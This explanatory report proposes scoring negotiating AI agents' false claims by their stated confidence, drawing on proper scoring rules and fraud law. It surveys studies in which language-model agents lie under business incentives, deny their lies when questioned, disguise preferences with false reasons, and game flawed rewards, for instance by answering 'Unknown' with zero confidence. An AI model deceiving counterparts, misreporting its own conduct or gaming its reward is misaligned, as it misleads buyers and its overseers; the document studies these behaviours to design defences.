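# Holding negotiating AI agents accountable for false claims in proportion to stated confidence

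## Why false claims in agent negotiations are hard to punish fairly

AI negotiating agents are programs that bargain on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal. The human or program an agent bargains with is its counterpart. Most of these agents run on large language models, which learn from text to produce text. When both parties to a deal use agents, the two programs exchange offers, arguments and statements of fact, often with no person following the exchange. Under a proposed rule called confidence-weighted accountability, an agent that makes a false statement loses more reputation the more confidently it made the statement.

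Some tools for tracking agents' reputations already exist. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the protocols that agents use to reach and pay for resources, along with ERC-8004, a proposed standard from the Ethereum blockchain community for checking whether an agent is who it claims to be and has behaved well. A registry can store a verdict on an agent's conduct, but someone still has to decide what verdict a false statement deserves.

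Suppose a seller's agent is offering a batch of refurbished battery packs and tells the buyer's agent that they hold at least 90% of their rated capacity. This is a claim, meaning a factual statement to the other side that can later turn out true or false, here through a discharge test. Based on its evidence, the seller's agent puts the probability that the claim is true at 70%. This is its belief, which here means only the probability the agent would report if asked a neutral question with nothing at stake. Before the seller's agent spoke, the buyer's agent put the probability at 50%, which is the buyer's prior.

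If the seller's agent had said "70% likely", a buyer's agent that trusted it would have moved from 50% to 70%. The flat sentence gave no probability, so a buyer's agent that takes it at face value moves close to 100%, roughly 30 points higher than the evidence supports.

### One failed test, several histories

Suppose the buyer tests the battery packs and finds that their capacity is below the claimed 90%. The seller's agent may have had a test report showing less than 90% and lied. It may have hallucinated, producing a figure without any capacity data because descriptions of battery packs usually include one. Or it may have had decent evidence, judged the claim 70% likely to be true, and been wrong, as it would be 30% of the time with such evidence. The buyer's agent sees the same claim and the same failed test in all three cases.

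For a fair rule, an honest error is a false claim whose stated confidence matched what the agent believed. Stated confidence is the probability of truth that the agent attaches to its claim, in numbers or in words. The seller's agent was about 70% confident in its claim but stated it as a certainty. If it had said "Probably, about 70%", its error would have been honest. It didn't quite lie, since it thought the claim more likely true than false, but it isn't blameless.

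The simplest reputation system only counts false claims. If an agent makes 100 claims and correctly judges each to be 70% likely to be true, about 30 will be false. A second agent makes 90 claims it knows to be true and tells 10 lies where lying benefits it most. The system ranks this liar well above the careful agent. The easiest way for the careful agent to improve its ranking is to make only claims it is sure of, but buyers then lose evidence that would have raised their confidence from 50% to 70%.

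Excusing honest mistakes makes it easy for liars to escape punishment. If a marketplace records only proven lies, every liar will blame bad data, and one failed test can't prove otherwise. Suppose one seller in ten is a liar who privately thinks the capacity claim has a 5% chance of being true, while the other nine sincerely think it has a 70% chance. The liar's claim fails 95% of the time and a sincere seller's fails 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new evidence, one failure raises the chance that the seller is a liar from 10% to only about 26%. Three independent failures by the same seller raise it to about 78%. A record over many deals can therefore identify liars more reliably than a single verdict can, provided that somebody keeps recording every failure, including innocent ones.

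### How often agents say false things

The most direct figures for bargaining come from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which 13 language models negotiated against one another. The scenarios, adapted from business-school courses, covered a job offer, a licence and the price of a service. Each side had a private brief with its limits and its alternatives to a deal. A separate model, GPT-5, then checked each transcript against both briefs and listed three kinds of lies: invented facts used as leverage (a boss's instruction, a legal requirement), false statements about the speaker's own budget or alternatives, and misstatements of a fixed rule.

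Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.40 lies per message, GPT-5.2 0.34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.32 and Grok 4 0.11. Models often lied more when they haggled over price alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0.23 lies per message in negotiations over several issues to 0.50 over price alone, and o4-mini-high went from 0.06 to 0.47. Zhu and colleagues think this is because a negotiator haggling over price has little to argue with except costs, urgency and outside quotes, which the other side can't check. The battery claim is easier to check, but only after delivery.

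These numbers leave out some misleading statements and count some mistakes as lies. They exclude opinions, so they would miss a case like the one in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), where a seller agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered $1.95 as a "fair price" when its lowest acceptable price was $1.29. The GPT-5 judge compared each statement with the speaker's brief and had no access to what the speaker believed, so a model that misread its own budget got the same mark as one that misstated it on purpose. Similarly, an invented legal requirement may be a bluff or a hallucination. The lies *PieArena* reports are better read as false claims of unknown origin. The counts are also uncertain. Over 96 transcripts, the judge's tallies correlated at 0.755 with the average of two human annotators, whose own tallies correlated with each other at only 0.64.

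In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents running on different models advertised real software tools to buyer agents under otherwise identical conditions. Each seller saw its tool's input format and one real output, and received a neutral instruction to get the tool selected more often. How far the advertising went beyond that evidence varied by an order of magnitude between models, so a buyer can't discount every agent's claims by the same amount.

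All these figures come from constructed settings, as does much of the wider research on buyer and seller agents that *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes. Agents have begun to trade real goods, however. *BazaarBench* (2026), a benchmark that checks trading agents' claims against recorded ownership and item condition, cites Project Deal, in which agents did so for their users. It describes the project as a study of, among other things, how the choice of model affected the deals people got, which is a different measure from the share of claims that were false. Rates from one-off exercises also may not carry over to a market where the same agents meet again.

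### What the agent knew

Separating lies from errors requires evidence of what the agent knew when it spoke. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gets this evidence by testing the agent's knowledge beforehand. A customer-service agent reads a company policy and a customer's record, then answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. At this stage, there is no customer present and no business motive. The agent then receives a private business objective that favours refusal, with no instruction to lie, and talks to a simulated customer. This conversation counts only if the agent answered the neutral question correctly, so if it now denies the entitlement, it contradicts a correct answer the same model gave earlier.

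The benchmark covers 18 models and 112 cases, including 64 where the company owes the customer something. With the incentive alone, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never made a false claim in the cases that counted, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 52% to 54% of them, depending on how trusting the customer was. The average across models was about 24% to 25%, and it rose to around 69% when models were explicitly told to deceive. This is the clearest evidence that some agents say what they know to be false because they have an incentive to. However, the preliminary question only checks whether the agent knows about the entitlement, so an invented fee or deadline could still be a hallucination.

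*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to tasks outside negotiation. The researchers gave agents the relevant facts and then judged whether the agents' reports misrepresented those facts. In tasks that required software tools, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented them 2.2% of the time under routine conditions and 36.8% of the time when the researchers added pressure, a reward, weak oversight or a conflict of goals. Honest reporting under routine conditions is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be honest in a negotiation.

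Another method is to ask the agent afterwards whether it believed what it said. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) paired six proposer models with three overseer models. The proposer sought approval for something that deserved rejection: a data-handling plan, code with a security flaw, or a research report that strayed from its protocol. A grader flagged statements that the scenario documents contradicted. After each run, the researchers asked the proposer whether it had said anything it believed was false at the time. They treat the number of false claims the agent acknowledges as a lower bound on deliberate deception, and the number it doesn't acknowledge as an upper bound on hallucination.

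| Instruction to the proposer | Runs with a false claim, acknowledged | Runs with a false claim, not acknowledged | Acknowledged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.6% | 2.9% | about 17% |
| Persuade, without fabricating | 18.4% | 38.3% | about 32% |
| Deceive | 65.0% | 12.5% | about 84% |
| Coerce | 19.8% | 22.4% | about 47% |

When agents were not pushed to influence anyone, false claims were rare, and up to five in six of the runs containing one may reflect plain error. When agents were instructed to deceive, the proportion roughly reversed. Because the likely cause of a false claim changes with the agents' instructions, neither punishing every false claim nor excusing every one can be right across a market where incentives vary.

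The bounds are loose, however. Among proposers instructed to deceive, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably failed to admit lying, rather than mostly hallucinating while under instruction to lie. A marketplace that treated false claims more leniently when the agent denied intent would reward such denials. The grader also made mistakes. An audit of 104 transcripts found that 23% of its flags were wrong, and after Smith and colleagues corrected for the main causes, human annotators still agreed with only 85% of the false-claim findings they checked. False claims can also be very effective. When the same researchers ran a real negotiation over a meeting time, separate from the table's approval tasks, the instruction to deceive raised the share of runs that ended on the proposer's favourite slot from 2.7% to 69.7%.

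An agent's private reasoning sometimes shows whether it lied. In a bargaining session reproduced in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), the seller noted in its private reasoning that it gained from the deal but told the buyer the opposite. Often the reasoning is less clear. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had personal agents divide up work for employees, two of whom privately refused to work with a certain colleague. Of 135 agents that pursued this preference, 107 gave false reasons or presented a true consideration as if it were the real reason, without being told to. In their reasoning, they frequently acknowledged evidence against a claim and still concluded that the claim wasn't false. Taraz and colleagues call this motivated reasoning but do not attribute intent. Since researchers who can read the full reasoning can't always tell whether a statement was a lie, a counterpart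 who sees only the message has little chance of doing so.

A buyer could try to catch false claims with a detector. *AgentDecept* (2026) replays transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applies simple classifiers to that second model's internal activity, so the method needs no access to the model that spoke. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms on neutral turns, the detector flagged 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1% it flagged 18.9%. That may be good enough for deciding whom to audit, but it is weak grounds for lowering an agent's reputation.

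A brief, a preliminary question or a later confession can show that an agent knew a fact and denied it. But the seller's agent didn't know whether the battery packs met the figure. It was 70% confident that they did, and a yes-or-no test can't record partial confidence.

### Making confidence carry the cost

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) observes that earlier work on dishonest marketplace agents either diagnoses the misbehaviour or edits the model, and proposes instead to design the penalties that a platform controls. Confidence-weighted accountability also relies on platform penalties, and it does not try to establish what an agent intended. The agent attaches a probability to its claim, and the platform adjusts the agent's reputation once someone has established whether the claim was true. If the claim was false, a seller's agent that said 99% loses more reputation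 than one that said 70%. When the adjustment follows a proper scoring rule, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its real belief.

If the penalty for a false claim rises with the confidence stated, lies tend to be penalized more than honest errors. A liar who wants the buyer to act has to sound sure, and so faces a high penalty when a test shows the claim is false. An agent that honestly reports 70% confidence faces a lower one. An agent that confidently hallucinates also faces the high penalty, but this seems acceptable because the buyer is misled just as badly and the principal is the one who can repair or replace the agent.

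This rule could fail in two ways. First, it may teach agents to understate their confidence. A seller's agent that is 70% confident in a claim should say so, but if higher stated confidence brings a larger penalty, it may say 55% instead. That protects its record but tells the buyer, who started at 50%, very little. Second, the rule may not protect honest error in practice. An agent that truthfully says 70% will still be wrong three times in ten and lose some reputation each time. If buyers read those losses as signs of bad faith, the careful seller is still punished for honest errors, as it was under the simple count of false claims.

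## Deciding which claims to score and recording how confident they were

To score a claim, a platform needs to know whether it was true and what probability the agent gave it before anyone checked. Much of what agents say while bargaining provides neither piece of information, so the platform must first identify which statements it can score.

### Statements worth scoring

While negotiating over the battery packs, the seller's agent might make any of these statements:

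| Type | Example | Score it? | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | "The packs hold at least 90% of rated capacity" | Yes | An independent test lab |
| Forecast | "The packs will arrive by 14 November" | Yes, after the date | The carrier, from its delivery record |
| Offer | "You can have the batch for 5% less" | No | Nobody, because an offer is neither true nor false |
| Sales talk | "These are superb packs" | No | Nobody, because no agreed test exists |
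| Reservation price | "I can't go any lower" | Not by default | Only someone who has seen the principal's instructions |

Forecasts are safer to score when the counterpart can't influence the outcome. If the buyer refuses a delivery until 15 November, the seller's forecast of an earlier delivery turns out false through no fault of the seller. Offers are commitments, so if the seller backs out, the buyer's remedy lies in the contract.

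American law distinguishes sales talk from factual claims. A bar-exam guide from the tutoring company Varsity Tutors explains that a seller who calls a car the best on the lot is only praising it, while one who says it has never been in an accident is making a factual claim. Agents often put both in one sentence. If the seller's agent promises "superb packs with at least 90% capacity", the platform should score only the claim about capacity.

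A reservation price is the worst price a party would still accept. A statement about it can be a lie, but checking it would require the principal's private instructions, and disclosing those would show the counterpart how much further it could have pushed. Many negotiators also expect bluffing about reservation prices and discount what they hear. The drawback of leaving such statements unscored is that agents would not be penalized for false statements about their own budgets, which the judge in *PieArena* counted as lies.

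The exemption shouldn't extend to statements about past offers. The Minnesota Supreme Court (1917) considered a property owner who had allegedly said he had never offered the property for less than $5,000. The court reasoned that if he had granted an option to buy it for $1,400, he had misrepresented a material fact. Past offers leave records, so a platform can score claims about them. It can also score a claim about a rival bid if the rival bidder is willing to confirm it.

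### Writing a claim so that someone can settle it

The battery claim can be checked, but the two sides could still argue about whether it was true. To prevent that, they need to agree on a threshold, a date, a test and a judge before the deal closes.

The threshold is 90%, but the original sentence leaves open whether every pack must reach it or only the average. The first is much harder to meet. If each of 20 packs independently had a 70% chance of reaching 90%, the chance that all of them would is below 0.1%. The claim needs a date because batteries lose capacity with age and use, so a pack that passes on delivery could fail six months later. It needs a specified test because measured capacity depends on the temperature and on how fast the tester drains the battery. The judge should be neither party, since a buyer who wants a refund gains from a failed test and a seller gains from a pass.

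With these details filled in, the claim becomes:

> An independent lab named in the contract will draw 20 packs at random from the delivered batch and discharge them at the rated current and 25 °C within ten days of delivery. They will average at least 90% of their rated capacity. Confidence: 70%.

The claim is now about what the lab will find. A sample of 20 can misrepresent a batch and instruments have errors, so the seller's agent has to allow for both when it states its confidence. In the running example, the agent's 70% confidence already allows for them.

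Lab testing also costs money, so for a small order the parties might rely on the monitoring chip that many battery packs contain, which is cheaper but less accurate. They should still agree on which measurement to use before delivery, because afterwards each side will favour whichever one suits it.

### Four ways to obtain the confidence

The simplest method is to require a numerical confidence for every scorable claim. The platform adds a field for it and blocks the message until the agent fills it in. Nobody has to interpret the agent's wording later, and the buyer's agent can use the number directly. However, an agent can always produce a number, even when it has little basis for one.

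A fixed scale of words is easier for human principals to read. The platform might define "even chance" as 50%, "probable" as 70%, "very probable" as 85% and "almost certain" as 97%, and show those definitions beside every message. The seller's agent would choose "probable". An agent that believed its claim 77% likely would have to round to 70% or 85%, but an error of seven or eight points is usually tolerable.

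The platform could also let agents write freely and have another model infer the probability. This works on old transcripts and on agents that were not built to report confidence. However, a word like "likely" has no fixed value outside a published scale. If the seller's agent means 70% by it, one reader may take it as 60% and another as 85%, so the agent could lose reputation over a number it never gave.

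Even judges disagree about how much certainty a phrase like "we believe" conveys. The pharmacy company Omnicare told investors "we believe" that its contracts complied with the law. In the lawsuit that followed, described in BrokeAndBroker's *BREAKING NEWS Supreme Court Vacates / Remands Omnicare Registration Statement Case* (2015), the investors argued that "we believe X is true" often indicates that X is in fact true. A federal appeals court sided with them, but the Supreme Court read the words as conveying an uncertain view. Experienced lawyers were arguing about two words in a formal document, and an automated reader of hurried messages would face harder cases. Inferring confidence from wording is better suited to audits than to routine scoring. An auditor could use it, for instance, to find messages whose tone or framing conveys more certainty than the number in the confidence field.

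Finally, the platform needs a default confidence level for claims made with no number or hedge, or agents could avoid every penalty by leaving the number out. A high default, such as 99%, matches how listeners take a flat statement. An American court made the same assumption in an opinion on the legal site Go Syfert. The defendants had allegedly stated without qualification that a company was making money. The court thought this implied that they knew it was, and that the plaintiff probably wouldn't have relied on them if they had said only that they were "informed and believe" so.

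Under this default, if the seller's agent says "they hold at least 90%" without giving a confidence level, it is treated as if it had entered 99% confidence, even if it left the number out because it was poorly designed. A sensible platform would require agents to enter a number, offer people the word scale, and keep the 99% default for messages that reach the buyer by other routes, such as email.

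### How well models' numbers match their accuracy

All of this assumes that a language model's stated confidence carries some information. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to answer three sets of questions and state their confidence. The largest errors they report come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where average stated confidence ranged from 51% for GPT-5-nano to 94% for Qwen3-Next-Think.

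The usual measure of accuracy for such numbers is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were correct, and average the gaps. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. These ten models had errors of between 47 and 85 percentage points:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error (points) |
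|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | 47 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 48 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 58 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | 82 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 88% | 85 |

A model that states 89% confidence on average has little room to be underconfident, so a gap of 50 points has to come mostly from overconfidence. But these figures probably overstate the problem for negotiation, because Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that models find unusually hard, whereas a seller's agent usually has documents about the goods. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found models' stated confidence reasonably well calibrated on other material, and newer models may do better than these ten.

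The same experiment tested whether models respond to penalties. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost a number of points stated in the prompt, and declining to answer earned zero. If the penalty is λ points, answering scores at least as well on average as declining only when the probability of being right is at least λ/(1+λ). That threshold is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. As the penalty varied from 0.1 to 100, the models kept answering almost everything and their stated confidence barely changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

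Describing the penalty in an agent's prompt therefore probably won't be enough to make its stated confidence more accurate. The models in this test didn't lower their stated confidence to escape the penalty either. But they were answering exam questions, with no buyer to persuade and no reputation that lasted beyond the prompt. Agents trained on their scores could behave quite differently.

Wang and colleagues also tried using a simple program, instead of the model, to withhold answers whenever the stated confidence fell below the threshold. In runs with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of each of the ten models on the hard exam. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a normalized scale. The researchers take this as a sign that the confidence figures are often useful, but most of the improvement could have come simply from answering less often. A program that withheld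 every answer would have scored zero, which is better than any of the ten achieved.

Calibration also varies with the subject. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) compared agents' self-reported confidence with correctness scores on medical, financial and general factual questions. GPT-OSS:20B was consistently overconfident, while smaller models such as Llama3:8B were either underconfident or inconsistent across domains. The correctness scores came from a small language model, Llama3.2:8B, so some of the apparent miscalibration may be scoring error. Still, if a model's calibration differs between domains, its good record on delivery dates is little evidence that its confidence about battery capacity is reliable.

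An agent can report 90% confidence in good faith and be right only half the time, which still misleads buyers. Once a platform has enough of the agent's past results, it can use them to correct the stated confidence. Buyers should treat a new agent's stated confidence as a rough signal.

### When a hedged claim is itself false

Suppose the seller's agent says "probably, about 70%" and the packs fail the lab test. The failure doesn't make the 70% wrong. But the agent was also reporting its own confidence, and that report can be false. If it privately gave the claim a 5% chance, it misstated its confidence, and this would be true even if the packs had passed.

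American law has long recognized this kind of falsehood. The Restatement (Second) of Torts is an influential summary, by legal scholars and practitioners, of the rules American courts apply when one person wrongs another. As Varsity Tutors paraphrases section 526, a speaker has the state of mind needed for fraud if they know the matter is not as they represent it, or if they lack the confidence in their statement's accuracy that they state or imply.

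That second ground covers the original unhedged claim about the batteries, because the seller's agent implied it was nearly certain when it was only 70% confident. A human seller who knowingly did the same to close a sale would risk a finding of fraud.

Courts reached similar conclusions well before the Restatement. Go Syfert's *Litchfield v. Hutchinson* reproduces an 1875 Massachusetts case about whether a horse was sound. The court held that the seller's fraud was claiming to know something he did not know. A buyer who relied on such a claim could recover his losses if the horse was unsound and the seller could have found that out by reasonable inquiry, even if the seller sincerely believed the horse was sound.

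The Supreme Court's decision in the Omnicare case deals more directly with hedged statements. Omnicare had included its "we believe" sentences in a registration statement, the document that a company files before selling securities to the public. The federal government later sued it, alleging that it took kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its stock sued as well. The Court held that an opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. It then described three ways in which an opinion can still make the company liable, according to the summary that BrokeAndBroker reprints. Each has a counterpart in the battery example:

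- The speaker doesn't hold the opinion. The seller's agent says 70% but believes 5%.
- The opinion contains a false fact. The agent says "going by last month's lab report, about 70%", and there was no lab report.
- The speaker leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable listener would assume. The agent says 70% without having seen any capacity data at all.

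Language models are particularly at risk of stating confidence without a basis, since they can hallucinate a confidence figure as easily as a capacity figure. An Illinois appeals court, in an opinion hosted by the Caselaw Access Project, considered a woman's praise of a builder as reputable and one of the best in the area, although he had never built a structure before. Quoting a legal treatise, the court explained that this could count as misrepresentation because an opinion from someone with special knowledge implies that the speaker knows facts that justify it. The seller's agent has such knowledge because it has access to the seller's records and the buyer doesn't.

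The Supreme Court also said that an opinion isn't misleading just because the speaker knew of some contrary fact and didn't disclose it, and a marketplace would do well to adopt the same limit. In the Court's example, a junior attorney doubts that a company's practice is legal, while six senior colleagues approve it. Leaving out the junior attorney's doubt would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if that attorney turned out to be right. Similarly, an agent that states 70% confidence has already signalled that some evidence points the other way, so it needn't list every weak pack in the batch.

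The precedent applies only partly here, because *Omnicare* interprets a securities statute that covers formal filings, in which investors expect considered opinions, and the Court stressed that context matters. Hedging can also protect a speaker more in court than under a scoring rule, which reduces the penalty for a hedged false claim but doesn't remove it. In the Minnesota case *Vogt v. Carriage Hills Golf Club*, a woman had said she "assumed" that someone had checked a problem. The court held that the word signalled doubt, so relying on her statement would not have been justified.

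A court can also question witnesses about what a speaker believed, but a platform has only stated confidence levels and test results. It therefore needs a record of many claims to tell whether an agent that states 70% confidence is being honest.

### Claims that are hard to score

Some claims never get a verdict, even when the parties have written them well. The deal may collapse before delivery, or the buyer may resell the packs without testing them. The platform should mark such a claim as unsettled and leave it out of the score, since counting it as true or false would invent a result. However, if unsettled claims carry no penalty, a dishonest agent will prefer claims that nobody can check. The platform can partly remedy this by telling the buyer's agent, before it relies on a statement, whether the statement has a test and a judge. If it has neither, the buyer's agent has good reason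 to stay close to its prior of 50%.

The platform should have the agent split a compound claim and give each part its own confidence number and test. Suppose the seller's agent says that the packs hold at least 90% of capacity, come from a single manufacturer and have new casings. It is 70% confident in the first part and 90% confident in each of the others. If the three are independent, the chance that the whole sentence is true is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 57%. An agent that attaches 70% to the sentence has overstated its confidence, perhaps without noticing, and a verdict of "false" wouldn't show which part was wrong.

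The stated confidence level can also be lost when one agent repeats another's claim. Suppose the battery refurbisher's agent tells the seller's agent that the packs are 70% likely to meet the figure, and the seller's agent tells the buyer's agent that they do meet it. The buyer now hears a claim that sounds nearly certain from an agent that may have no evidence of its own.

Courts have often excused people who innocently pass on false information. In *Smith v. Badlam* (Sherburne, 1941), a case before the Vermont Supreme Court, a buyer said the defendant had described an apple orchard as having 3,500 trees when it had 2,500. The defendant was an agent who had got the figure from his principal. According to the headnotes in vLex's copy of the case, he wasn't liable because he didn't know the figure was false, he hadn't presented it as his own, and the buyer hadn't understood it as his. In *Stevenson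 v. Barwineck*, available on Justia, a Wisconsin court similarly declined to treat agents as knowing what their principals knew. The Restatement comment it quoted makes an exception for agents who know or should know of the misrepresentation.

If a marketplace applied this leniency to AI agents, sellers could exploit it. A seller with a bad test report could withhold the report from its agent, supply only the 90% figure and let the agent repeat it in good faith. The penalty should fall on the seller's reputation as well as the agent's, because the seller controls what the agent sees.

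An agent that relays an outsider's claim should also pass on the speaker's name, stated confidence and the settlement terms. The buyer's agent would then know that the refurbisher is 70% confident in the claim, and the platform would count any error against the refurbisher. If the seller's agent makes the claim in its own name instead, it has to state its own confidence, and the platform scores the agent on that figure.

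## Choosing a penalty that rewards honest confidence

Once the lab has tested the battery packs, the platform knows how confident the seller's agent said it was and whether the claim was true. It must use both facts to adjust the agent's reputation. If it leaves the reputation unchanged for true claims and lowers it for false ones, with a larger penalty for higher confidence, every agent does best to state the lowest confidence the platform allows.

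### Why charging only false claims fails

Suppose the platform charges an agent q² for a false claim, where q is the agent's stated confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The charge is about 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.36 at 60%, so it rises with stated confidence, as confidence-weighted accountability seems to require. The agent pays only if the claim proves false. If it believes the claim is true with probability p, it puts the chance of paying at 1 − p, so its expected charge is (1 − p)q².

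The seller's agent believes its claim is 70% likely to be true. If it states 70%, its expected charge is 0.3 × 0.7², or about 0.15. Stating 50% reduces the expected charge to 0.075, and stating 0% reduces it to zero. The stated number doesn't affect whether the claim is true, so the agent minimizes its expected charge by stating the lowest confidence the platform accepts. An agent that believes its claim is 95% likely to be true has the same incentive. Replacing q² with a steeper or gentler curve doesn't help, because any charge that rises with stated confidence is smallest at the lowest confidence.

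A minimum of 50% wouldn't help either. Every agent would say 50%, and the buyer's agent, whose prior is already 50%, would learn nothing.

Rewarding true claims without penalising false ones creates the opposite problem, because an agent that loses nothing by being wrong should always sound certain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that many tests of language models have this flaw. A correct answer earns a point and a wrong one scores no worse than "I don't know", so guessing is the best strategy. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini under this system. Yet o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

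The platform therefore has to score true claims as well as false ones, and give a hedged true claim a lower score than a confident one. The difficulty is setting the reward for true claims and the penalty for false ones so that an agent gains nothing by hedging or bluffing.

### The condition for honest reporting

Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a better expected score than the honest one, though another may do equally well. A strictly proper rule gives every other report a worse expected score, according to the definition in Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005). *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces a general description of such rules to 1956, and researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology developed them further in the 1970s. Weather forecasters use "hedging" for any gap between what they think and what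 they forecast, and *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) explains that proper rules discourage it.

To find out which rules are proper, let f(q) be the score for a true claim and g(q) the score for a false one. An agent with belief p that states q expects

p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q).

For the honest report to be best, this expression must be at its peak when q equals p. A smooth curve is flat at its peak, so its slope there is zero:

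p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0.

Here f′ and g′ are the rates at which the two scores change as stated confidence rises. The platform doesn't know the agent's belief, so the equation has to hold for every p between 0 and 1.

The equation gives how fast the penalty must grow relative to the reward. When a claim is 70% likely to be true, an agent that states slightly higher confidence has a 70% chance of earning the extra reward and a 30% chance of incurring the extra penalty. The expected gain and loss cancel if the penalty grows 70/30, or about 2.3, times as fast as the reward. At 95%, it must grow 19 times as fast.

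A flat point could also be a minimum, so the slope on either side of it matters. If the equation holds at every level of confidence, the slope of the expected score is f′(q)(p − q)/(1 − q). As long as true claims earn more at higher confidence, this slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expected score is highest when the agent states its real belief.

The q² charge fails the test because true claims earn nothing at any confidence, so nothing offsets the penalty. A linear rule, under which the agent gains q if the claim is true and loses q if it is false, also fails. The agent's expected score is pq − (1 − p)q, or (2p − 1)q. For the seller's agent this is 0.4q, so its best report is 100%. An agent that believed the claim was 40% likely to be true would expect −0.2q, so its best report would be 0%. For every belief except exactly 50%, the best report is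 either 0% or 100%.

The same problem arises in training models. *SanSi* (2026) describes a decision model that assigns probabilities to its options. If training gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, the expected reward is the probability on the correct option. The model does best by putting all its probability on one option, so it learns which answer to give but not how sure to be. Subtracting the stated probability from the reward corrects this, and the training then follows a quadratic rule on average.

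### Quadratic and logarithmic rules

The punish-only charge needs only a small repair. The platform keeps the charge of q² for a false claim and adds a charge of (1 − q)² for a true one:

f(q) = −(1 − q)² and g(q) = −q².

This is the quadratic or Brier score. The penalty for a true claim is now 0.09 at 70% confidence and 0.0025 at 95%, so the rule also penalizes excessive caution. The slopes, 2(1 − q) and −2q, satisfy the equation. An agent that states confidence q when it believes p lowers its expected score by (q − p)². Overstating by 10 points therefore lowers the score as much as understating by 10, and an error of 20 points lowers it four times as much.

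The logarithmic score is the main alternative. It gives ln q for a true claim and ln(1 − q) for a false one, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is strictly proper too, but it treats confident falsehoods much more severely:

| Stated confidence in a false claim | Quadratic loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
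| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | unlimited |

Proper rules can differ this much because they give different weight to different listeners. Suppose many buyers hear the claim, and each will act on it only if its probability exceeds some threshold t. The agent persuades every buyer whose threshold is below its stated confidence. For each of those buyers, it gains 1 − t if the claim is true and loses t if it is false, so an agent that gives the claim probability p expects to gain p − t. An agent that thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true therefore does best by stating 70%, which persuades only the buyers with thresholds below 70%.

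Adding up these gains and losses over all the buyers gives a proper scoring rule. If there are equal numbers of buyers at every threshold, the result is half the quadratic score plus a constant. The logarithmic score results when buyers are concentrated at thresholds near 0% and 100%, with about 25 times as many at 99% as at 50%. Gneiting and Raftery credit the general version of this result to a 1989 paper by the statistician Mark Schervish.

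The logarithmic rule is useful where the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters, as it might for a claim that a battery won't catch fire. Most negotiating claims don't need that precision, and the unlimited penalty is a serious drawback. If an agent stated a claim with 100% confidence and the claim was judged false, perhaps because of a lab's mistake, its average penalty would be infinite however accurate it later became.

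A platform can limit the penalty by refusing extreme confidence values. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests confining stated confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5%, similar to a proposal from 1966. The largest possible loss under the logarithmic rule is then about 5.3. That is still more than ten times the loss for a false claim stated with 35% confidence, so one bad verdict could outweigh a long run of good ones. For ordinary claims about goods, the quadratic rule is safer.

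### Scoring a claim against what the buyer already thought

The plain quadratic score is also flawed, because an agent can never score above zero. If the seller's agent honestly says 70%, its expected score is −0.21, whereas it would score zero by staying silent. An agent trying to maximize its total score would therefore speak only when it was almost certain, just as it would under a simple count of false claims.

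Tan and colleagues observed a related failure when they trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, to answer questions and state its confidence. When the reward was only the quadratic or only the logarithmic score, the model answered almost no questions correctly, even on the easy part of a mathematics set, where ordinary training reached 95% accuracy. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a perfect score, and giving a wrong answer is easier than solving the problem. In training runs with this kind of flawed reward, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

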